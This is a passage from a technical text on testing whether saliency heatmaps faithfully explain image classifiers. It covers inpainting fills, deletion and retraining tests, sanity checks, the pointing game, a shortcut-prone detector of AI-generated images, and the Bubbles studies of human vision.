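Another reply is to make the altered picture look natural. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, begin with what it would mean for the classifier not to have seen a region. Let $x_r$ be the pixels in the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the picture. The probability of class $c$ without the region is then an average over everything that could plausibly have been there:

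$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

Nobody knows the true distribution of plausible contents, so Chang and colleagues sample from an inpainter, a network trained to fill gaps in photographs. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel its own probability of being kept. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps with the inpainter, and adjusts the probabilities over 300 rounds to find a small region that keeps the class score high. This takes about a minute per picture.

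Chang and colleagues compared fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One test crops the picture to the marked region and gives lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognises. The strongest inpainter scored −0.021, against 0.728 for random pixels, 0.766 for blur and 0.836 for mean colour. But its maps were worse at matching the boxes people had drawn around the objects, with an error of 57.0% against 50.8% to 53.1% for the other three fills. Chang and colleagues didn't expect a good match, because a small region can be sufficient without filling the object's box. Matching a box measures plausibility, so the first test bears more directly on what the network uses.

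The inpainter limits the method, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* used the same inpainter and found that when it had to draw a whole background around a bird, it pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. The study therefore uses the inpainter only to remove objects, the task closest to its training. Chang and colleagues preferred to search for a region to keep, which risks these background errors, because a search for a region to remove can succeed by raising the score of any of the other 999 classes and so marks more irrelevant spots.

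A better inpainter may restore the evidence that the mask removed. Lindl and colleagues show this with a photograph of rose hips. The mask covered three of them but left thin traces at their edges, and the modern inpainter LaMa used the traces to draw the rose hips again. The classifier's confidence stayed high. An older inpainter had likewise completed the half-hidden freight car. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that what a perfect inpainter fills in adds information about the class.

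If a cow's head is hidden but the rest of the cow is visible, the inpainter draws another head, because that is the most plausible way to fill the gap. The score stays the same, so the map is blank there. By Chang and colleagues' definition, this need not be an error, since the head adds nothing that the surroundings didn't already imply. But the network might recognise cows by their heads alone, and the map would then be blank at the only place the network uses. This happens because the map measures whether the rest of the photograph implies a head, instead of whether the network relies on the head.

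Lindl and colleagues widen each mask to cover the traces. With 8 extra pixels on every side, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the confidence fell sharply. On average over 100 photographs, however, 3 extra pixels did best in the crop test, scoring −1.816, compared with −1.766 for no widening, −1.692 for 8 pixels and −1.625 for ordinary LIME. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs. A wider mask also hides more of the neighbouring regions, so it is less clear which region caused the drop.

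Realistic pictures are weak evidence that a fill works. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, LaMa's fills scored 6.7, LIME's flat colours 30.5 and the older inpainter 56.5. But an inpainter that restored every hidden object perfectly would also score very well, even though it had removed nothing.

Generated fills also take longer and make the maps somewhat less repeatable. Lindl and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per map with LaMa and 4.4 with flat colours. Over repeated runs, agreement in the ranking of the top regions (1 is complete agreement) was 0.889 with flat colours, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with the older inpainter. They suggest that inpainting lowers agreement partly because the content drawn for a region depends on which other regions are hidden. The earlier study found that an inpainter made LIME's maps more repeatable, but it used a different classifier,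 fewer samples and other measures of agreement.

An inpainter can add an object when it fills a large gap, so Cohen and colleagues never fill more than half the picture. They also have the generator draw the class that the classifier ranked second, and check whether the classifier's answer switches to that class. A switch to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. The test works only for classes that the generator can draw.

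### Four fills on one breast-scan classifier

A study of breast scans shows how much the fill can affect a comparison of heatmap methods. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used 1,022 magnetic resonance scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and kept each patient's scans in the same set. In their classifier, a vision transformer processes each slice of a three-dimensional scan, and a second transformer combines the results into one answer.

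The tests covered seven heatmap methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only attention weights and give the same map for every class. The other five use gradients and make a separate map for each class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine the gradients with attention weights, while Grad-CAM and its relative HiResCAM combine them with the network's internal features.

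To score a map, Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in its order of importance and averaged the classifier's confidence along the way, so a lower deletion score is better. They removed patches in four ways: black, white, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which stops the rest of the network from receiving anything from the chosen patches. The scores for the class-specific methods were:

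| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black fill, Grad-CAM scores only 0.008 better than a random order, and their 95% intervals overlap. Under attention masking, the margin is 0.176. The margin differs mainly because the random order's score changes, while Grad-CAM's hardly does. Black patches sharply reduce the classifier's confidence wherever they are, even in a random order. HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random under black fill and clearly better under attention masking.

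The scores under black are also close to 0.333. A classifier that gave the same output for every scan would average 0.333 over the three classes, because its probabilities add up to 1. Black patches seem to have brought the classifier close to this constant output almost immediately, so no map could show much.

In this experiment, Poolpol and colleagues rescaled the scans to standard deviations from the mean and set black to −10 and white to +10, both outside the range of every test scan. When the fill was instead the darkest value in the scan, Grad-CAM's lead over random was 0.153, nearly as large as under attention masking. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the out-of-range values rather than from using a flat fill.

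The leading method also changes with the fill. Gradient Attention Rollout scores best with a black fill, Grad-CAM scores best with white and with the darkest value, and the two tie under attention masking. The leads are at most 0.010 and the intervals always overlap, so 116 scans are not enough to establish which of the two is better. The study tested the two attention-only methods only under attention masking, where they scored 0.407 and 0.413. It gives two figures for GMAR under that fill, 0.412 and about 0.445, but neither is close to the leading methods' scores.

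Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. The wide gap it produced between random and other orders supports them, since a test is of little use if it can't tell a random map from one that isn't. Their classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, though it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest than at separating either of the other two classes. A map should be faithful to a network however accurate the network is, as they argue, but a weak classifier may lose confidence more easily when patches turn black. They also tested only one classifier on one task.

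## Testing a map by deleting what it marks

If a heatmap marks the pixels a network relies on, deleting those pixels first should lower the score faster than deleting others. Petsiuk and colleagues built two tests on this idea when they introduced RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the pixels with the highest values on the map to zero and run the network again.
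3. Repeat with the next-highest pixels until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area is a good result. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so doubling every value on a map, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the result.

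### A worked curve

The toy cow classifier illustrates how the areas arise. Its score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if a head or tail is visible and 0.3 if grass is visible. Each row below takes the patches in a different order.

| Order | Score with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass, head, tail, sky | 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| head, tail, grass, sky | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
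| head, grass, tail, sky | 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| sky, head, grass, tail | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The area is measured under straight lines joining the points. In the first row, the average heights of the four segments are 0.85, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the area is their mean, 0.51.

The first two orders tie in both tests, although one puts the grass first and the other puts the animal first. A good deletion score therefore doesn't show whether the grass or the animal matters more. The third order has the best possible insertion area but not the best deletion area. When two parts are redundant, restoring either one is enough to restore the score, but the score doesn't fall until both are deleted, so no single order can have the best area in both tests.

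The deletion test does detect the occlusion map's blind spot here. That map marks only the grass and leaves the head, tail and sky tied at zero. With ties broken at random, its deletion area averages 0.61. A RISE map with enough masks ranks the head, tail and grass equally, above the sky, and averages 0.54. A random order averages 0.68.

### The scores from 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet's validation photographs. For ResNet-50 the results were:

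| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding 64-pixel patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also came first in both tests on VGG16. But the comparison doesn't include a random pixel order as a baseline, so it doesn't show how far any of the four maps is from chance.

An earlier version of the test did include one. Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and averaged the drop in score over the steps:

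$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. The test stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because it was meant to compare only the order of the most relevant regions. On one collection of scene photographs, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Without the random order for comparison, the results would have shown only that gradient maps came last among three methods.

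### Judging hidden pixels by hiding pixels

RISE and the deletion test both record the class probability after hiding pixels, RISE by multiplying them towards zero and the test by setting them to zero. If zeroed pixels lower the probability in some places because the altered image is unlike the network's training images, RISE marks those places and the test then confirms them, so agreement between the two can't reveal this shared error.

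An occlusion map can still fail the deletion test, as it does for the toy cow, because the map records the effect of hiding each patch alone and the test removes patches cumulatively. The circularity is a bigger problem for comparisons between kinds of map. Grad-CAM doesn't hide pixels, so its maps can't reflect the peculiarities of the fill, and part of RISE's lead over it could come from this difference.

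### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training new networks on the damaged images, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to the networks being tested. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), replaces the pixels a map ranks highest with the mean colour in every training and test image. They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and at each level trained five networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. If the map is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are removed.

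A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels replaced at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but retraining on such photographs raised accuracy to 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, and a tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the label.

Three common kinds of gradient map did no better than a random order under ROAR, and often did worse. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector with no access to the network. All three had appeared to work when Hooker and colleagues ran the test without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better than random. The study didn't include occlusion maps or RISE.

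Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test no longer examines the original network, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also accept that accuracy may not drop if other pixels carry the same information.

Because of this second possibility, a faithful map can score badly. Suppose the original network recognises cows only by the grass, and the map correctly marks the grass. Networks retrained without grass would learn to recognise the animals, so accuracy would stay high and the map would get a bad score. ROAR measures where a dataset's images hold information about the labels that is hard to replace, and a network that relies on a shortcut may use other information.

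### Holes that give away the answer

A retrained network can also learn to use the holes themselves. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so deleting what it marks leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can get the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the good map fails the test.

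*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* separates the contributions with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. With $x'$ as the filled image, $C$ as the class and $M$ as the mask of removed pixels,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side governs how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask itself. The third term cancels some of the second, but it falls to zero when the filled image reveals the mask completely, and filling with a flat colour nearly does this.

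The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network trained only on the masks from one kind of map reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

The proposed remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills in missing pixels so that the mask is harder to see. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Because some neighbours may also be missing, the program solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

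The new fill made the rankings of eight heatmap methods much more consistent. With a flat fill, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

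ROAD also tests the original network, because it skips retraining, and this removes the main objection to ROAR. But agreement between rankings shows only that the result depends less on the procedure. Procedures can share a bias, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps. This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where a new method scored slightly below Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations under ROAR but matched them once its maps were smoothed. Occlusion and RISE maps are smooth by construction, so they could benefit from the same bias.

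### Scrambling the network

A map that shows what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in stages, working back from the output towards the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients, which multiply accumulated gradients by the pixel values, still showed a bird's outline after several blocks of layers were randomized. The signs of the values no longer matched those in the original map, but a person glancing at the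 picture could easily have missed that.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which helps explain why the maps still looked sensible.

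A map that stays the same when the weights are random fails these checks and is useless for some purposes, such as finding a fault in the weights. Passing proves much less, because a map can depend on the network and still describe it badly. An occlusion map consists of differences between the network's outputs, so scrambling the network will normally change the map whether or not the grey patch distorted those differences.

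### The pointing game

Other tests compare the map with labels drawn by people. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which takes the highest point on a map for a class. The point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes.

Photographers tend to put objects in the middle of the picture, which makes the pointing game easier. Always pointing at the centre scored 69.5% on the VOC07 collection, higher than the 68.1% one published method scored on one of the networks. On the more crowded COCO photographs, this strategy scored 27.7%. Petsiuk and colleagues report much higher scores for RISE with VGG16, 87.3% on VOC07 and 50.7% on COCO.

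The scoring assumes that the network should use the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a network recognised a car by the road it was on, a map that correctly highlighted the road would lose points. Zhang and colleagues show a likely case among their own failures, where the map for "sink" peaked on the tap. The game counts this as a miss, although the network may well have used the tap, as the object detector tested with D-RISE did.

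A high score in the pointing game is therefore good evidence that a map is faithful only if something else has shown that the network relies on the object. The game suits Zhang and colleagues' purpose, which was to locate objects using a network that wasn't trained on object positions.

### A detector that had learned file formats

Kuturin and colleagues combined several of these tests in their study of detectors for AI-generated product photographs. They compared maps for two versions of a detector that differ because of a shortcut in the data.

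The real images were 169,751 photographs from customer reviews, which the hosting service had already converted to WebP. The 16,776 generated images came from ten image generators and were JPEGs. No product appeared in both the training and the test data, which guards against memorising products. But the real and generated images differed in format in both sets, so this separation did not prevent the network from using format to tell them apart.

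When Kuturin and colleagues converted the generated test images to WebP, the first detector's score fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254 (guessing would score about 0.09). Conversion might have caused the drop by destroying the traces of generation, so they ran five public detectors on the same files. Those detectors' scores changed by at most 0.07, some up and some down. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because the public detectors were already weak on these photographs, but the later repairs also count against it.

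The researchers tried to repair the detector by converting the generated training images to WebP and leaving the real ones unchanged. This half-repaired detector scored 0.9976 on test images prepared in the same way. But when it received generated images in their original JPEG format, it gave them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated and caught only 24.7%. In a small manual check, it labelled every file that had passed through the researchers' converter as fake, including real photographs. It had learned to rely on traces of that converter in place of the original shortcut.

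Putting both classes through an identical final conversion worked, raising the score on files in their original formats by an average of 0.176 across twelve training runs. The final detector scored 0.892 on these files, but it is still sensitive to encoding. In a further test, its predicted class changed for a third of the images under at least one of eight encodings, compared with 59% for the half-repaired detector.

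### Seventeen maps against a random one

Kuturin and colleagues tested the maps by blurring the regions each map marked, most important first, and computing the average drop in the detector's logit. They then subtracted the drop for a random map of the same photograph. A map passes if the average difference is positive and its 95% interval excludes zero.

Besides the random map, they included two controls that don't use the detector, a blob in the centre of the picture and an edge map. These two are among the seventeen maps, so the other fifteen were attempts at explanation.

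In one set of test images, an AI tool had changed a single region of each real photograph. The half-repaired detector classified 96 of 100 such photographs as real, and no map beat the random one. The logit was negative on nearly every photograph regardless of what was hidden, so there was little for any map to explain. On 60 fully generated images, two of the thirteen methods that could be measured passed, about as many as Kuturin and colleagues would expect by chance.

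On the final detector, twelve of the seventeen maps beat random on 200 edited photographs, and eight did on 60 generated images. Neither control did on either set. The table shows a selection of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Map | Advantage on edited photographs | Advantage on generated images | Pointing game | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 (0.148 to 0.208) | +0.106 (0.071 to 0.148) | 0.800, on 5 photographs | 15 |
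| Occlusion | +0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | +0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) | 0.605 | 45 |
| Attention Rollout | +0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | +0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) | 0.420 | 2 |
| Superpixel ensemble | +0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | +0.059 (0.026 to 0.089) | 0.440 | 12 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) | 0.098 | 0.1 |
| Centre control | +0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) | 0.560 | under 0.1 |
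| Edge control | +0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) | 0.650 | 0.3 |

RISE and occlusion score highest on both sets of images, and their scores are too close to separate. Their intervals also lie entirely above those of the centre and edge controls. These controls matter because a random map removes scattered patches, whereas a real map tends to remove compact areas, and the two kinds of damage may affect a network differently. The centre control removes a compact area too, and it scored poorly.

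The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because this run treated each edited photograph as an independent observation even though many share nearly the same background. In other runs, grouping photographs by scene widened the intervals for the location scores by 5% to 64%. Even a 64% increase would leave the intervals for RISE and occlusion far from zero.

### A map that leads without marking anything

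RISE had the highest advantage on edited photographs, but it gave positive relevance to some part of the picture in only 5 of the 200. RISE adds up masks weighted by the score, which here was a logit, and the logit is negative when the detector classifies a picture as real. A sum of masks with mostly negative weights is negative everywhere. RISE can still do well on the deletion test because the test uses only the order of the pixels, which can still be right.

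That can't fully explain the result, because the detector recognised 75 of the 200 photographs as generated, yet only 5 maps had positive values. RISE hides about half of each picture, which may have removed enough evidence to turn the logit negative. Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction would give the maps a meaningful zero. The maps tested lacked it, so a program that coloured only positive values would have left 195 of them blank. RISE's score of 0.800 in the pointing game is based on the other five photographs, which are too few to support a ranking.

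### Landing on the edit is a different skill

The edited photographs come with a mask of the region that the AI tool was asked to change, so Kuturin and colleagues could also check whether the maps marked that region. The edge control scored 0.650 in the pointing game, higher than every method that marked something on all 200 photographs. Although an edge filter uses no information about AI editing, it scored well because edits often add or alter an object with strong outlines.

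The methods ranked differently when scored on how well the whole map overlaps the edit. The superpixel ensemble scored 0.466, the centre control 0.462, and occlusion 0.256. One of the researchers' own methods passed the deletion test on both sets of images but overlapped the edits less than a random map did.

Much of the centre control's success comes from large edits, which nearly always cover the middle. On the eight largest edits it scored 0.925 against the ensemble's 0.743, but on 58 small ones it scored 0.290 against 0.336. The masks also don't show exactly where the evidence is. With one of the three editing tools, about a third of the changed area typically lay outside the region the tool was supposed to change. A faithful map that marked changes outside that region would lose points, like the map of the road in the car example.

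### Changing the fill again

The main comparison used only blur, the same fill used to build the occlusion map, and Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge that this favours such maps. They couldn't use a generative inpainter instead, because it would add the traces that the detector looks for.

They tried a second fill on the half-repaired detector. With blur, their three superpixel maps had done worse than random, with average advantages from −0.755 to −1.055. Filling the marked regions with the mean colour instead raised the averages to between +0.781 and +2.359. The fill also altered the comparison in the breast-scan study, but here it changed the sign of the average advantage.

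Every interval included zero under both fills, and a few photographs dominated the averages. The map with the average of +2.359 beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. The reversal is therefore too weak to show that the superpixel maps are good under one fill and bad under the other, but someone who had tried a single fill and reported only the average could have published either conclusion. Nobody has yet repeated the check on the final detector, where the twelve maps passed.

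### What a passed test establishes

The twelve maps that passed contain information about the final detector. On average, blurring the areas they mark changes its output more than blurring random patches does, and a map that didn't depend on the detector would be unlikely to pass so clearly. The result applies only to the combination of map, detector and fill tested. The same kinds of map had failed on the half-repaired detector, so this test can't show that RISE is faithful in general.

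A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. An interval that includes zero may mean that the map is uninformative, that there were too few images, or that the detector's output changed little no matter what was removed.

An average is also weak evidence about any particular map. Someone relying on a single heatmap can run the deletion test on that photograph and compare the result with those from 99 random deletion orders. A map unrelated to the network would beat all 99 about 1% of the time. The random orders should delete blobs about as large as those on the map, so that the test doesn't compare compact holes with scattered ones. Repeating the test with a second fill would show whether the result depends on the blur.

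A map that passes all these tests can still leave out redundant evidence, and it can't show that the evidence is of the right kind. The first detector of generated photographs responded to compression traces. Blurring a region destroys these traces, so a map could pass by marking the places where they were strongest. A moderator who saw a product highlighted might conclude that it looked artificial, when the detector had responded to the file format. Kuturin and colleagues found this shortcut by converting the files, not by looking at a map. They present their preferred map as a way to locate edits rather than as an explanation.

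## What the maps say about attention

People often say that a heatmap shows where a network "looks". The word can refer to three different things:

- where a person's gaze lands, which an eye tracker records
- the attention weights inside a transformer, which set how much each patch contributes when the network combines information
- the regions whose removal changes the answer

Occlusion maps and random-mask maps measure only how much a classifier's output changes when parts of the image are hidden. A person's gaze and a transformer's attention weights can both differ from this effect. A person can see a cow's horns while looking at its nose, and a transformer can give a large attention weight to a patch that hardly affects its output.

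### Faces seen through holes

Psychologists made random-mask maps for human viewers 17 years before RISE. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique that shows a person a picture through randomly placed holes with soft edges and relates what was visible to whether the person answered correctly.

In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) used the technique with 45 students, who first learned to recognise ten people from photographs with neutral and happy expressions. One group of 15 then named each face, another said whether it was male or female, and the third said whether it was expressive. A program split each photograph into layers, from fine detail to coarse shapes. It covered the layers in grey, opened holes at random places and added the layers back together. It adjusted the number of holes to keep each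 student right about 75% of the time. Each student did 1,000 trials, and only the last 500 counted.

If $W_i(\lambda)$ is how visible point $\lambda$ was in trial $i$, the map for each layer is

$$B(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} W_i(\lambda)}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} W_i(\lambda)}$$

This is a RISE map with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, divided by how visible each point actually was. It has the same offset, so a region that nobody uses gets a value of about 0.75, just as the sky in the toy cow picture got the average score.

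The three tasks produced different maps. In the finest layer, the eyes, mouth and chin mattered for naming a face, the eye on the left of the picture mattered for telling men from women, and the mouth mattered for judging expression. A map therefore depends on the task as well as the face, much as a network's heatmap depends on the class as well as the image.

Part of the difference between tasks may come from the procedure, because the groups saw different amounts of each face. Students needed an average of 33 holes to name a face, 20 to judge its sex and 15 to judge its expression. The share of a picture left visible can change the ranking of redundant parts, as the goldfish and toy cow examples showed.

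Bonnar and colleagues also combined the layers into maps they called attentional maps. These predict where a person should attend in each task, but the experiment didn't record eye movements. The journal version, *Show me the features! Understanding recognition from the use of visual information* (Schyns, Bonnar and Gosselin, 2002), likewise derives the allocation of attention from the Bubbles results.

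### Where people look and what they use

*Spatio-temporal dynamics of face recognition in a flash* (Vinette, Gosselin and Schyns, 2004) cites a strong correlation between eye movements and Bubbles maps, but points out that a fixation doesn't show what a person does with the information at that spot. In the paper's experiment, ten people each saw 5,100 faces for 282 milliseconds through holes that opened and closed. The eye on the left of the picture began to matter between 47 and 94 milliseconds after the face appeared, and both eyes mattered after that. People make only seven or eight eye movements a second, so their gaze could not have followed such a quick change.

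Gaze can also settle on a region that isn't the main source of information. *Culture Shapes How We Look at Faces* (Blais, Jack and colleagues, 2008) found that Western participants looked mostly at the eyes and mouth, while East Asian participants looked more at the centre of the face. Someone reading a gaze heatmap of the second group could wrongly conclude that they recognise people mainly by the nose.

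Caldara, Zhou and Miellet (2010), in *Putting Culture Under the ‘Spotlight’ Reveals Universal Information Use for Face Recognition*, tested this with a window that followed the gaze of 30 Western and 30 East Asian participants and hid the rest of the face. When the window was too small to show the eyes or mouth from the nose, the East Asian participants looked at the eyes instead. They went back to the nose when the window was large enough to show both from there. The two groups were about equally accurate throughout. This suggests that the East Asian participants had been taking in the eyes with their peripheral vision, although the small window may itself have changed what they used.

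According to *Start Position Strongly Influences Fixation Patterns during Face Processing*, the absolute location of a fixation can reflect where the eyes started as much as it reflects the face or the task. The paper recommends comparing several starting positions.

### Do the holes change the strategy?

The problem with the small window also applies to Bubbles. Gosselin and Schyns had tried to rule it out with a control experiment, in which people recognised faces about as well from the parts Bubbles had marked as from whole faces, and much worse from the remaining parts.

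Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, considered good performance with only the marked parts visible inconclusive. Equalising total contrast had made those parts stand out more than they did in a whole face. Redundancy was a more serious problem. If a person normally uses one of several informative features but can use any of them when the others are hidden, Bubbles will mark them all. The person will then perform well when shown all the marked features, despite usually relying on only one.

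Murray and Gold demonstrated this with a shape task. They showed people four discs, each with a wedge cut out. In one version the wedges faced inwards, so people saw an illusory square between the discs. In the other, the wedges all faced the same way and no square appeared. The wedges were slightly rotated, and people had to say whether the shape was "fat" or "thin".

Earlier experiments had used reverse correlation, which adds faint random noise to the whole picture and measures which noise pixels push people towards each answer. All eight people tested this way on the second version used a single disc. When Murray and Gold showed that version to three people through holes, all three used two or three discs. With the illusory square, people in the earlier experiments used whole sides of the square, including the empty gaps where they saw edges. A Bubbles map can't mark those gaps, because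 a hole that shows only a blank area doesn't help anyone answer.

Murray and Gold also showed mathematically what Bubbles misses. They modelled a person who multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results with some internal noise, and chooses picture $X$ if the total is high enough and picture $Y$ otherwise. If $T$ is the grid of weights, reverse correlation recovers $T$ up to a constant factor. The expected Bubbles map is

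$$\mathbb{E}[B] = u + v \cdot b * b * \big(T \odot (I_X - I_Y)\big)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are constants, $b$ is the shape of a hole, and $*$ means blurring. Where the two pictures have the same pixel value, their difference is zero, so, apart from the blurring, the map shows nothing there even if the person gives that place a large weight. The double blur also limits the map's detail.

According to Murray and Gold's *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns* (2004), Gosselin and Schyns replied in *No troubles with bubbles* that the linear model was too simple for research on visual categories. They also argued that single-pixel holes would let researchers recover the weights by dividing out the difference between the pictures. They reported a face experiment in which Bubbles and reverse correlation gave roughly similar results, and noted that people see partly hidden objects all the time.

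Murray and Gold answered that the division fails wherever the pictures are the same or nearly the same, and that people often use those places. They also objected that another of the reply's experiments used 400 to 700 tiny holes, while earlier Bubbles studies had used about 25 larger ones. Mainly, they argued that the holes did change people's strategy in the shape task, so one task in which they didn't can't show that they never do.

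Murray and Gold are right about that, but their example doesn't show that the face maps were wrong. People do adapt over a long Bubbles experiment. In Vinette and colleagues' study, the average number of holes people needed fell from 244 to 84 with practice, and they came to rely more on the eyes of the faces they were shown. The holes also affect where people look. *Influence of Low-Level Stimulus Features, Task Dependent Factors, and Spatial Biases* reports that 94% of fixations on pictures shown through holes landed within three degrees of the centre of a hole. Murray and Gold suggested instead making every pixel slightly brighter or dimmer at random, which would leave the whole picture visible.

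A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from the masks during a test, so it can't adapt to them as people do. But hiding part of an image can still make it respond to evidence that would have made no difference in the whole image. Suppose one classifier looks for a cow's head and uses the tail only if the head is hidden, while another always accepts either. Their outputs match for every combination of hidden patches, so no occlusion or RISE map can distinguish them. Replacing the cow's head with a sheep's head might, because the first classifier would rely on the sheep's head and the second would still accept the cow's tail.

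### What an attention weight does

In a vision transformer, each patch's list of numbers is a token. Many of these networks also have a class token, which collects information from the patches and from which the final layer computes the scores. In each attention layer, a token gives every token a weight and adds up their contents in those proportions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad o = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

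The network computes the query $q$ from the receiving token, and the key $k_i$ and value $v_i$ from token $i$. The query has length $d$. The weights add up to 1. Each layer has several "heads" that do this in parallel with different weights. A raw attention map usually colours each patch by the weight the class token gives it in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

The weight $\alpha_i$ shows how much of $v_i$ goes into the sum, but not what $v_i$ contains or what later layers do with it. Suppose a single attention head gives the grass a weight of 0.7 and the cow's head 0.3, and that their values for "cow" are 0.1 and 2.0. The output is 0.07 + 0.60 = 0.67. Removing the cow's head gives the grass the full weight and lowers the output to 0.1. Removing the grass instead raises the output to 2.0, even though the attention map is brightest on the grass.

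Researchers studying text models were the first to debate whether attention weights show what a network uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace found very different sets of attention weights that produced the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted words often had little effect on the predictions.

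Raw attention in later layers has a further problem, because by then each token already contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace it back to the input. Each layer also passes a token's old content forward unchanged, so rollout mixes the head-averaged attention matrix $W_l$ of layer $l$ equally with the identity matrix $I$ and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

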